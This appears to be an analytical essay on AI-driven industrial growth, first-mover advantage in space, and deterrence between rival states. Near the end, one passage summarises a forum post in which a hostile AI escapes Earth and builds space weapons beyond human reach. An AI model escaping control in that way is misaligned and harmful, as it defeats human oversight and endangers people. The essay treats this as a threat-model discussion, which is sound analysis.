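Moving AI data centers to orbit matters most for physical attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable. Orbital data centers would bring that situation closer by removing insiders who could sabotage the projects. They would also make strikes less deadly, because a government could destroy satellites without bombing its rival's homeland. This would make the threat of a strike more believable,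 and a government more likely to carry it out.

A strike on satellites might still escalate further than the attacker intended. Starmind will send most of its data through laser links, including those of the Starlink network, which armed forces use. If China attacked Starmind only to slow an American AI project, American commanders would see missiles hitting satellites tied to their own communications and could mistake the attack for the start of a war over Taiwan. This risk resembles the one Acton described for missile-warning satellites.

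Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts the whole scheme, and simple arithmetic supports the doubt. Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every year and an attack destroys a share f of it without stopping the supply of new chips. After t years the country has 2^t − f times its original capacity, so it is back where it started after

t = log₂(1 + f)

years. If a tenth of its chips are in orbit and the attack destroys them all, the country recovers in about seven weeks. Even destroying nine-tenths of everything it has, in orbit and on the ground, would set it back only 11 months.

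An attack limited to orbit could stop an AI project only if most of the project's chips were there, and van Berkel's work on links suggests that training will stay on the ground for some time. Inference matters too, because a country that uses AI for research needs to run many copies of it. But a government that destroyed a rival's orbital data centers in the next few years would accept much of the risk of a war in space to gain only a short delay. To delay the rival longer, it would have to attack data centers and chip factories on Earth.

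## Growth models of an AI-driven space industry and the first mover's lead

A country that doubles its computing capacity every year recovers quickly from an attack on its data centers. Factories, mines and power stations grow much more slowly, mainly because they need workers. If AI and robots could do that work, physical industry might double every year too, and a country that started early could gain a lead its rivals fear they will never close.

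### How fast automated industry could grow

The best-supported estimate comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each holds. The calculation assumes that workers are replaced by robots and chips, which the economy can build like any other machine, and that all output is reinvested. With 2017 production methods, output would double roughly once a year. With construction delays included, it would still double in well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

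Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and building factories faster would achieve little because there would be too few workers to staff them. Robots would remove that limit, which is why Binder gets such fast growth while assuming no new invention except AI that can do people's jobs at a competitive cost.

This is the speed of an economy that has already automated, and getting there would take longer. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity production takes about four years to double the first time and two the second. Some tasks might also be hard to automate, but if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow about 20-fold before labor ran short.

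Binder acknowledges in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, but says they usually get this result by assuming that AI will not replace most labor. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what AI will be able to do, which cannot be determined from the tables.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in *The industrial explosion* (2025) that the first fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because some living things reproduce that fast. Nobody has built machines that reproduce at that rate, so yearly doubling has much better support than monthly or weekly doubling.

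### Why industry might leave Earth

Earth receives very little of the Sun's light. If R is Earth's radius (6,371 km) and D its distance from the Sun (150 million km), the share is

πR² ÷ 4πD² = (R ÷ 2D)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. People use energy at a rate equal to roughly 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. Energy use could therefore double about 13 times before it matched all of that sunlight, and another 31 times before it matched the Sun's whole output. At one doubling a year, those points are 13 and 44 years away.

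Heat would become a problem on Earth before then. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the planet gets from the Sun, Earth would warm by tens of degrees. Industry in space could radiate its heat away without warming Earth.

A country could thus go through around ten doublings at home before it needed much energy from space. It might still want to claim space resources earlier to stop a rival from getting them.

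### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries start from the same size and double their industry in the same time d, but one starts earlier by a time t. Once both are growing, the first is always larger by a factor of

2^(t/d)

| Doubling time | Six-month lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Six months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Three months | 4 | 16 | 256 |
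| One month | 64 | 4,096 | About 17 million |

A one-year lead is a modest advantage if industry doubles every year and an overwhelming one if it doubles every month. In both cases the ratio between the two countries' production stays constant, and the second country reaches each level of production one year after the first.

The second country can also overtake the first if it reinvests more. Suppose the leader reinvests half its output and its industry doubles in size every 20 months, while its rival starts two years later but reinvests everything and doubles every 12 months. The rival catches up five years after the leader began, when both have grown eightfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian governments could gain this advantage because they can sustain higher savings rates and ignore environmental rules. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson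 and MacAskill discuss whether such states could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial race.

A lead behaves differently if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, for example because a larger economy does more research and improves its robots faster. A simple equation for this is

dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y is output, Y₀ is its starting value and k sets the pace. The table compares two separate economies that start at 2 and 1, with k = 0.05.

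| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |

The ratio rises from 2 to 11 in nine years, even though the two countries have the same technology and savings rate. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 10, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth.

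### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson uses this equation in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He gives two arguments that the country leading in AI could end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. The first is that growth will accelerate as the table shows.

Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade with one another grow somewhat like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country got the new technology at the same time, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the United States' share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial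 revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, and the supply chain for chips runs through many countries. Davidson considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half the total, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in under two years. It could also avoid most of the loss by separating from its rivals gradually.

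Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. The leader has to invent robots that others can simply buy and take apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by selling their services abroad. German companies, for example, could use American AI to build advanced robots in Germany, which would then build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, most likely by a bloc that extended today's export controls on chips.

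Copying also takes time. If a foreign company needs six months to copy a machine and the leader's industry doubles every month, the leader will have grown 64-fold by then and may have replaced the machine with a better one. But the foreign company would presumably use AI to copy it, which could shorten the delay. The spread of technology therefore checks the leader much more if rivals can use AI nearly as good as the leader's than if the leader keeps its best systems to itself.

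Davidson's second argument is that a country could seize resources that nobody owns, above all sunlight in space. If a country with 60 percent of world output took 60 percent of these resources, its share of output would not increase, but it could make a temporary lead permanent. On Earth, the leader eventually runs into physical limits and the others catch up. If the leader claims most of the Solar System while it is ahead, the others can match its technology and still have far less energy. Davidson leaves open whether space is winner-take-all, meaning that a country with 60 percent of output could take more than 90 percent of the resources.

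### Building solar collectors from a planet

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give a rate at which industry in space might grow, in a model where machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Their paper, *Eternity in six hours*, aimed to show that an advanced civilization could spread between galaxies, and the swarm would power the launches.

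Their machines start with one square kilometer of solar collectors on Mercury. A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet. Half of the material can be made into more collectors, and making them and putting them in orbit takes five years.

These figures imply a growth rate. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square meter, so each square meter of collector provides about 300 watts for lifting. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so 300 watts lifts roughly 1,050 kg a year. Half of that is usable, and a square meter of collector weighs 3.9 kg. Each square meter therefore supplies material for about 135 more every year, which start working five years later. If the swarm grows at a steady rate r, then

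r = 135 × e^(−5r)

and r is about 0.98 per year, which means that the swarm doubles every eight and a half months.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that mining would consume Mercury in 31 years, with most of the mining in the last four. The last collectors would be in place about five years later. They argue that the details matter little because almost any self-reinforcing process of this kind finishes in a few cycles.

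How far behind a country trying to catch up would be depends heavily on the model's details. The doubling time of eight and a half months comes almost entirely from the five-year processing delay. If processing took one year, the same equation would give a doubling time of 2.3 months, and a one-year lead would mean a 37-fold advantage instead of a 2.7-fold one. The model also assumes that mines, factories and launchers always keep pace with the power supply, and it does not count the material needed to build them.

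A later model produces much slower growth. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes a swarm built from Mars that uses part of its power to make and launch more collectors and sends the rest to users. If 30 percent of the power goes to expansion, exponential growth begins only after 115 years. If 99 percent goes to expansion, the swarm delivers 10 to 100 terawatts to Earth after about 45 years, compared with the roughly 20 terawatts humanity uses now.

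Both models depend on machines that can run themselves far from Earth. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) described a fully robotic, self-copying factory as beyond the technology of the time and proposed that astronauts supervise the machines. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but no one has demonstrated a factory that can copy itself, even on Earth.

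### Is space winner-take-all?

Growth alone makes space winner-take-all only when the lead is several doubling times long. If two countries build collectors until they have used all the sunlight, and neither interferes with the other, the leader's share is 2^(t/d) ÷ (1 + 2^(t/d)), where t is the lead and d is the doubling time. With the eight-and-a-half-month doubling time, a one-year lead gives the leader 73 percent, a 27-month lead gives it 90 percent, and a lead of almost five years gives it 99 percent. If industry in space doubled every month, a lead of just over three months would be enough for 90 percent.

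Some people who study the long-term future think such leads are likely. They describe a contest with three stages: control of Earth, control of the Sun's energy, and control of other star systems. If nobody wins the first stage, a country that is behind on Earth could still win the second by being the first to start building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Even a thousandth of a full swarm, at one-third efficiency, would produce about 700,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The first builder might also disguise its early collectors as the power supply for an asteroid mine.

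If the leader's first collectors cost $500 million and the swarm doubled every eight and a half months, a rival that began four years later would need about $26 billion worth of collectors to match the leader. NASA spends roughly that much in a year, so a great power could afford it, though making and launching that many collectors quickly might be harder.

Critics of the three-stage model reply that countries might settle the contest on Earth first. The machines that could build a swarm could also build factories on Earth, where industry has room to double many times, so a country could become dominant before it needed much from space. They also doubt that any rival with the technology would wait, because a year without growth would be ruinous while others were doubling. The work would probably be hard to keep secret too, since developing self-copying factories for deep space would take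 a research program larger than Apollo.

These replies are persuasive if several countries can launch large amounts of cargo into space. A country with the robots but not the rockets would have to wait. According to *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, reusable rockets, in-house production and learning from experience give launch companies a self-reinforcing advantage. SpaceX's lead in launch could therefore become a lead in space industry. According to a Forethought podcast, the first country to industrialize space would also get more chances to improve its designs and could build from material it didn't have to launch from Earth. The podcast also discusses whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

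Whether a first mover keeps its lead may depend on the resource. Good sites at the Moon's south pole, where there is probably ice, are limited, and the Belfer Center's *New space race* argues that arriving first can bring influence over who uses such places later. Sunlight is much harder to monopolize, because a latecomer could put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade the ones already there. The country whose collectors best withstand heat might then beat the one that started first. The leader could try to prevent this by force, but then the outcome would depend on its military strength, and its early start would matter only indirectly.

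### Why a country might attack before it falls behind

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, fast technological progress could lead to a preventive attack. A leading power that sees a rival about to overtake it may fight while it still has the advantage. A country that is already behind could also choose to fight early if it expects the gap to widen.

The strength of this motive depends on the type of growth. If both countries are already doubling at the same rate, the weaker one does not fall further behind in relative terms by waiting, so it has little reason to attack now rather than later. If growth speeds up with size, as in the second table, the weaker country falls from half its rival's size to an eleventh in nine years, and each year of delay makes an attack harder. The motive is also strong when one country has started growing and the other cannot yet, because the ratio of their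 sizes keeps rising until the second country starts.

An early attack could cause a long delay. If it destroys a share f of an industry that builds itself, the industry must regrow from what is left, which takes

d × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f))

Destroying nine-tenths of the industry sets the owner back 3.3 doublings, or more than three years if the industry doubles yearly. An attack on data centers alone would cause a much shorter delay, because the machines that build replacements would survive. If the industry doubles monthly, the owner would recover from the larger attack in just over three months.

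An attacker trying to stop a rival's space industry from growing would have to act early. If every factory built one copy of itself each year, one factory would become eight in three years and 1,024 in ten. At first, the industry might depend on a few launch sites and a single base on the Moon. Once the base could supply itself, bombing launch sites would no longer stop its growth, and the attacker would need weapons that worked over much longer distances. But early on, the attacker would also know least about the rival's intentions, because a small lunar factory looks much the same whether its owner wants to dominate the Solar System or supply a research station.

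A weaker country can rely on nuclear weapons to deter a stronger one. The American economy is many times larger than Russia's, but the United States cannot dictate to Russia, because Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country that trusts its second-strike capability can tolerate being much poorer than its rival. It has more reason to attack if it thinks the rival's growth will eventually produce a working defense against its missiles, such as a far larger version of Golden Dome.

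### Does abundance lower the stakes?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a reason for optimism. If AI could make everyone many times richer, leaders would have more to lose from a war and less to gain from a slightly larger share. Most people would rather be sure of 80 percent of a huge fortune than have an 80 percent chance of all of it. They add that countries have tended to fight less as they have grown richer.

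However, a country whose economy has grown tenfold may be unable to defend itself against one whose economy has grown ten-thousandfold, so it has to consider what the leading country will do with its power.

A rough model separates the two considerations. Let q be the chance that the leader will use its lead to dominate the weaker country, D what the weaker country would lose if that happened, and B what it would gain from growth if the leader shared. Suppose that a preventive attack would work, leaving the weaker country where it is now minus the cost of the war, c. Attacking beats waiting when

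−c > (1 − q)B − qD, or equivalently q > (B + c) ÷ (B + D)

With B = 5, c = 5 and D = 20, the country attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 40 percent. If the gains from sharing are four times as large (B = 20), the threshold rises to 62.5 percent. Abundance makes an attack less likely, but a country that puts the chance at 70 percent attacks in both cases, and one that puts it at 20 percent attacks in neither. If the losses from war would exceed the gains from domination (c > D), the country never attacks. A nuclear war could easily cause losses that large.

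Abundance therefore does the most good when the leader can make a believable promise to share.

### Can the leader credibly promise to share?

Timing affects whether such a promise is believable. Before anyone knows who will win, two countries with similar chances both gain from agreeing that the winner will share. Afterward, the winner has no selfish reason to keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want the United States and China to agree early. But the United States already has some idea of who would win in space because of SpaceX's lead in launch, so it has less reason to bargain.

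MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could make promises binding. For example, two countries might build automated armies that would refuse to break a treaty. Each country would have to check the other's systems without learning how to defeat them, and both would have to trust that the AI would behave as designed. Current methods for aligning and monitoring AI are too unreliable for a government to safely stake its survival on them.

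If the leader allowed its rival to own launch sites, robots and factories from the start, the rival could rely on things it controls rather than on the leader's goodwill. Davidson treats the spread of technology as an obstacle to one country outgrowing the world. For the same reason, that spread could reassure rivals, because a country that can build its own robots has less to fear from being a year behind. The leader would give up part of its advantage in return for a lower risk of attack. This trade looks better if the industry doubles yearly than if it doubles monthly, because a year's delay would halve the leader's relative size in the first case and could eliminate nearly all of it in the second.

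Intelsat, the first global system of communications satellites, is a precedent for sharing a space technology before its value was clear. The United States and other countries created it under temporary agreements. MacAskill's Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better* explains that the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations on permanent terms began five years later, and the permanent terms took effect four years after that. But Intelsat offered no country the chance to dominate the others, so it is weak evidence that a leader would share when the stakes were much higher.

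### What the law allows now

The Outer Space Treaty bans "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, so no country can declare an asteroid its territory. The treaty has no detailed rules on mining, and MacAskill notes that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate it. The United States interprets the treaty permissively and lets its companies own what they extract.

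The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles agreed between the United States and partner countries, also treat extraction as compatible with the treaty. They provide for "safety zones" around operations on the Moon to prevent harmful interference. A company with a safety zone around the best ice deposit could in practice keep others away from it, even though the zone is not a territorial claim. Bennett School (2026) warns that private decisions about safety zones and resource claims could soon resemble acts of government.

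Sunlight is even less regulated. Spacecraft already orbit the Sun on solar power without legal objections, and no agreement limits how much sunlight one country may collect. A country could therefore build most of a swarm without clearly breaking any law, and its rivals would have no agreed point at which to object. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that clear rules would make other countries more likely to step in while they still could. Such rules might deter a resource grab, but they could also give a rival legal grounds for a preventive attack.

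### Proposals for restraint

MacAskill and Moorhouse list several possible limits. States could ban the ownership or use of some space resources, require UN approval before anyone claims them, or cap how many objects each country sends into orbit. These limits could be temporary, or they could be "if-then" limits that apply only after some event, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

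States might accept a conditional rule more easily because it would require nothing of them today. But the 1 percent trigger could leave little time. If the space economy doubled every year while Earth's stayed the same size, it would grow from 1 percent to 100 percent of Earth's in 6.6 years. If it doubled every month, that would take less than seven months. Intelsat's members needed nine years to move from temporary to permanent terms, so states would have to agree on the details as well as the principle before the trigger is reached.

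The trigger might also never be reached. If industry on Earth and in space both doubled every year, space's share could stay at half a percent while its industry grew a thousandfold in a decade. A limit based on how much power a country collects in space would avoid this problem. The trigger could also be based on AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments could treat the point when AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers as the start of an explosion in AI research, though a rival would find that harder to verify than the number of collectors in orbit.

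Binder doubts that restraint would last, because a country that allowed automated industry would be vastly richer within a few years. Even if the United States and China both refused, another country would eventually allow it. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder also discusses why competition makes a slow-growth agreement unstable.

MacAskill is more hopeful that countries could agree to limit their expansion. Factories and power stations are visible and take time to build, so a country could see a rival breaking the agreement and respond. Many leaders would also prefer to avoid growth fast enough to threaten their own position. If each country limits its expansion as long as the other does, both can do better than in an all-out race.

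Binder's argument is stronger for industry on Earth than for industry in space. Almost any country could host robots, but very few can launch heavy cargo, and others can see every launch. An agreement among the few launching countries could hold back a race for space resources even if growth on Earth continued. The agreement would become harder to enforce once a factory beyond Earth could build its own rockets.

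The leading country's government may be the hardest to persuade. Bennett School describes a dilemma for governments that depend on a dominant national company, since limiting its power could slow them down against their rivals. European states faced a similar choice with chartered companies such as the East India Company, which acquired some government powers, and tolerating these companies did great long-term harm. Bennett School proposes that the US government take limited ownership stakes in strategic space companies to gain some oversight, and coordinate with its Artemis partners so that they do not all depend on one provider.

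## Whether distance protects the defender beyond Earth orbit

A country that moves its industry away from Earth also moves it away from most existing weapons. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the model of a solar swarm built from Mercury, argued in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours that distance could change who has the advantage in a war. Sandberg considers Earth orbit dangerous because satellites, missiles, lasers and debris are close together and moving fast. A missile fired at someone on Mars would take months to arrive, giving them time to move away. But Sandberg expects the advantage to shift again as technology improves. A power that had learned to travel between stars could easily reach any part of a single solar system, so rivals might find it hard to share one.

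### How far a target can move

A target that accelerates at a constant rate *a* for a time *t* can shift its position by ½*at*², so doubling the time quadruples the shift. An electric engine could sustain an acceleration of 0.1 millimeters per second squared, about a hundred-thousandth of Earth's gravity, for months. An attacker with a laser sees the target where it was one light delay ago (the time light takes to travel between them), and the beam takes as long to arrive, so the target has twice the light delay to move. If the attacker fires a missile that can't steer, the target has the missile's whole flight to move.

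The table uses a distance of 384,000 km to the Moon, from Johnson (2026), in *Autonomous Navigation in Cislunar Satellites*.

| Target seen from Earth | Light delay, one way | Missile flight | Shift before a laser hits | Shift before a missile hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEO, 1,000 km away | 0.003 s | 10 minutes | Almost none | 18 m |
| GEO | 0.12 s | 5 hours | Almost none | 16 km |
| Moon's distance | 1.3 s | 3 days | 0.3 mm | 3,400 km |
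| Mars's orbit | 3–22 minutes | 8.5 months | 7–360 m | 25 million km |
| Asteroid belt | 10–35 minutes | 15 months | 70–880 m | 79 million km |

The flight times to Mars and the asteroid belt are for fuel-saving routes, and a faster missile would leave less time to dodge. The shifts also ignore gravity, which matters over several months, but simulations that include it show the same benefit from extra time. In *Orbital Simulations on Deflecting Near-Earth Objects by Directed Energy* (2016), Zhang, Walsh and colleagues found that an asteroid's miss distance grows roughly with the square of the time a laser spends pushing it. A force of 2 newtons, about the weight of a large apple, can move a 325-meter asteroid by two Earth radii in 15 years.

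A missile that can steer is much harder to escape. To follow a target that dodges throughout the flight to Mars's orbit, it needs about the same delta-v as the target, 2.2 km/s. With an exhaust speed of 30 km/s, either craft would use about 7 percent of its mass as propellant. That is over 700 tonnes for a 10,000-tonne habitat, but only about 70 kg for a one-tonne missile. A large habitat therefore can't rely on dodging, and the main benefit of distance is that it gives the habitat's owner months to shoot the missile down or blind it. Sandberg has not worked out how good a homing missile could be.

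Distance also doesn't protect a defender if the weapon starts nearby. The space between Earth and the Moon has about 1,728 times the volume inside GEO, according to The War Zone's *Space Force Wants Its Operations To Extend To The Expanse*, so a defender has far more space to search for weapons lying in wait. Rivals may also operate close together because they want the same things. Two countries mining ice at the Moon's south pole could be a few kilometers apart, and neither would get three days' warning of an attack by the other.

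### How far a laser can reach

A laser beam spreads out as it travels. Zhang and colleagues give the approximate width of the spot it makes as

spot = 2λL ÷ d

where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance to the target and d is the width of the laser array. Their estimate is that vaporizing rock takes about 10 megawatts per square meter, so a beam that is too wide only warms its target.

A wider array focuses better and has room for more solar panels, so its reach grows with the square of its width. Hibberd (2024), in *Minimum Safe Distances for DE-STAR Space Lasers*, gives the power of proposed square arrays meant for deflecting asteroids and pushing spacecraft. With a wavelength of one micrometer, these powers imply the following reach for vaporizing rock:

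| Array width | Power | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 7 megawatts | 47,000 km, a little beyond GEO |
| 1 km | 700 megawatts | 4.7 million km, 12 times the Moon's distance |
| 10 km | 70 gigawatts | 470 million km, beyond Mars at its farthest |

Nobody has built anything close to the larger arrays. But an industry that doubled every year could expand one square kilometer of array to 100 in less than seven years, and much of the solar system would then be in range. This supports Sandberg's view that safety depends on how a weapon's range compares with the distances between rivals.

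Small spacecraft could still sometimes dodge. With Mars at its farthest, the 10 km array makes a spot 80 meters wide, while the spacecraft in the first table could be anywhere within 360 meters of its expected position. The attacker would need about 80 spots to cover that area. With Mars at its closest, the spot is 11 meters wide and the spacecraft can move only 7 meters, so a spacecraft 20 meters across could not dodge.

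Such an array would alarm other countries even if its owner wanted it only for asteroids. Hibberd calculated how far away each array would have to be to deliver less than 100 watts per square meter at Earth, about a tenth of normal sunlight. The 100-meter array would have to be at least 0.1 to 0.7 times as far from Earth as the Sun is, the 1 km array beyond the asteroid belt, and the 10 km array at least 30 to 40 times as far as the Sun. Hibberd suggests physically preventing the largest arrays from pointing at Earth, but rivals would need to verify that restriction.

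### Targets that cannot move

A lunar base gains little from distance, because anyone can calculate where it will be years from now. It gets three days' warning of a missile from Earth but can't move out of the way. It can dig in, and the ground then shields it and absorbs its waste heat. Domes on the surface are far more fragile. Nautilus describes an argument by the astrobiologist Charles Cockell that a large enough hole in a dome could kill thousands of people, and that this shared fragility might keep the peace through mutually assured destruction. That works only if both sides have people living in domes, since a country with robots on Mars and all its people on Earth would have less to fear.

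Large solar collectors often cannot move far enough to escape a beam. A collector one kilometer wide has to shift by more than 500 meters to avoid a beam aimed at its center. At the acceleration in the first table, it could not move that far in time even with Mars at its farthest.

A dense swarm of solar collectors recreates the crowding of Earth orbit on a much larger scale. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated that in an unguided swarm surrounding the Sun at Earth's distance on random orbits, a collector would hit another after about two months on average. The resulting cascade could destroy the swarm within days. A collector's average time to a first collision is inversely proportional to the share of sunlight the swarm blocks, so it would be about 160 years in a swarm a thousandth as dense.

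Builders would presumably choose orbits that don't cross, and *Dust to Dust* (2026) notes that the cascade of collisions starts when the orbits begin to cross. An attacker who corrupted the guidance software could therefore let the swarm destroy itself. Distance would hardly help the defender, because a radio command takes at most 22 minutes to reach Mars. Sandberg worries more about computer viruses and other "information weapons" than about explosions, partly because an attacker who knows a target well needs little energy to harm it.

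### War between galaxies

The case for defense is strongest at distances far greater than any government needs to plan for today. In a November 2025 essay, the researcher Beren Millidge imagined a war between two equally advanced civilizations, one in the Milky Way and the other in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away.

Millidge thinks lasers would be devastating against planets and stars because their paths are predictable and the beam arrives without warning. But by the time the beam arrived, the attacker's targeting information would be five million years out of date, so the beam could hardly hit habitats that changed course at random.

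Projectiles moving near the speed of light could steer toward such habitats. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) calculates that each kilogram moving at 90 percent of light speed would carry the energy of 28 megatons of TNT. A defender who saw the launch would have over 250,000 years to prepare and would only need to push the projectile off course.

Invasion fleets would do worst, because they would have to brake where everyone could see them and then fight an enemy supplied by the industry of a whole galaxy. Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would need far fewer resources than the attacker, but that this advantage shrinks over shorter distances, so war between neighboring solar systems would be much more evenly balanced.

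An anonymous review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises nine objections but concludes that defense probably does dominate. Its main objection is that laser beams would spread far too much. Millidge suggested that arrays thousands of kilometers wide could focus on an area a few hundred kilometers across in another galaxy. The review says this would take an array 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ meters wide, although its own formula gives about 10¹¹ meters, or two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Even the smaller figure is a serious problem for Millidge's lasers, but lasers that are harder to focus also make attack harder, which strengthens the case for defense.

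The review also points out that black holes, which Millidge proposed as shields, can focus light onto whatever is behind them, and that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. It estimates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules, which is a lot of energy. But launching it at 90 percent of light speed would take about a million times as much.

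Two other objections are harder to answer. According to the review, it is circular to assume that the two sides are equal, since a civilization with a long head start might overwhelm the other. All these calculations also depend on known physics. Faster-than-light travel or some unforeseen weapon could overturn them, and a civilization able to fight such a war would probably know much more physics than we do.

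### If one side leaves space empty

A short post on the forum LessWrong, *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, argues that a defender who stays on Earth could lose to an attacker who grows elsewhere. It considers a world with several superintelligent AIs, some of which protect people from the others. The protective AIs might obey companies, police forces or armies that have no mandate to expand into space. If a hostile AI escaped Earth, it could use resources in space to build a huge laser or redirect an asteroid, and nobody on Earth could stop it.

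The post generalizes this into a "minimum viable defense theorem". If gathering resources can give someone a decisive advantage, defenders must gather enough to beat any weapon that others could build from what remains. The same reasoning could apply to a country whose rival expands into space. But if both countries follow this rule, each has to keep claiming resources because the other might use them, which is likely to lead to an arms race.

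A commenter replied that large structures in space are fragile, so a defender on Earth could wreck a giant laser with a cheap projectile. The post's author tended to agree, but added that an AI could build its weapon farther away.

Who is right depends on how early the defender acts. Suppose an attacker starts with one square kilometer of collectors and doubles it every eight and a half months, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's model. That rate assumes sunlight as strong as it is at Mercury, so growth farther from the Sun would be slower. A laser that doubled the light falling on Earth would need about 250 million square kilometers of collectors, which would take almost 20 years to build. Anyone looking for the collectors would probably notice them long before then.

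But the attacker would have 100 square kilometers in under five years, enough for the 10 km array that could vaporize rock at Mars's distance. That array could also shoot at approaching missiles, and it would more than triple in size during the 15 months a missile takes to reach the asteroid belt. The commenter's reply is therefore persuasive only for the first few years.

To prevent this, a defender would need telescopes that could find new industry early and weapons that could reach it in time. It would not have to occupy the whole solar system. Between rival states, however, acting early means attacking an installation while its purpose is still unclear.

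### Dispersal and second-strike capability

Scattering forces could make a disarming first strike very difficult. Suppose a country hides retaliatory weapons at separate places around the solar system, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. The attacker's chance of destroying every weapon would be about 36 percent if there were 20, but only 0.6 percent if there were 100. These odds apply only if each weapon's survival is independent of the others', and a shared software flaw could disable them all at once.

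Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, makes a similar argument about civilizations around different stars. To escape punishment, an attacker must identify the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate and avoid provoking anyone else. If it is 95 percent sure of each, its risk of punishment is still

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5 percent

and at 90 percent the risk rises to 34 percent. Korhonen also points out that long flight times remove the need to keep weapons on constant alert. A country whose surviving forces can retaliate months later has time to check whether an alarm is false.

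*Colder Wars*, an essay by Gwern, argues that deterrence would fail in space because an attacker could redirect a comet from the victim's own solar system and nobody would know whom to retaliate against. Gwern was writing about war between stars, where this is more plausible than among countries on Earth. Few countries could reach the outer solar system, and others would see their launches, so a redirected comet would be much easier to trace than sabotage by software. A comet from beyond Neptune would also take about 30 years to fall to Earth on a fuel-saving path, which would leave time to deflect it.

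Dispersal would protect industry and weapons long before it protected many people. Cities on Earth cannot move to avoid attack, so an attacker's cities would remain vulnerable to whatever weapons its victim had left. This could make deterrence robust if both sides had dispersed.

Reaching that point would take many years. The first factories would be at known sites on or near the Moon, within range of lasers whose light would reach them in just over a second. Distance would therefore give them little protection in the early years, when a rival would have the strongest reason to attack preventively. Until both sides had dispersed, deterrence would depend mostly on nuclear weapons on Earth, especially those on submarines.
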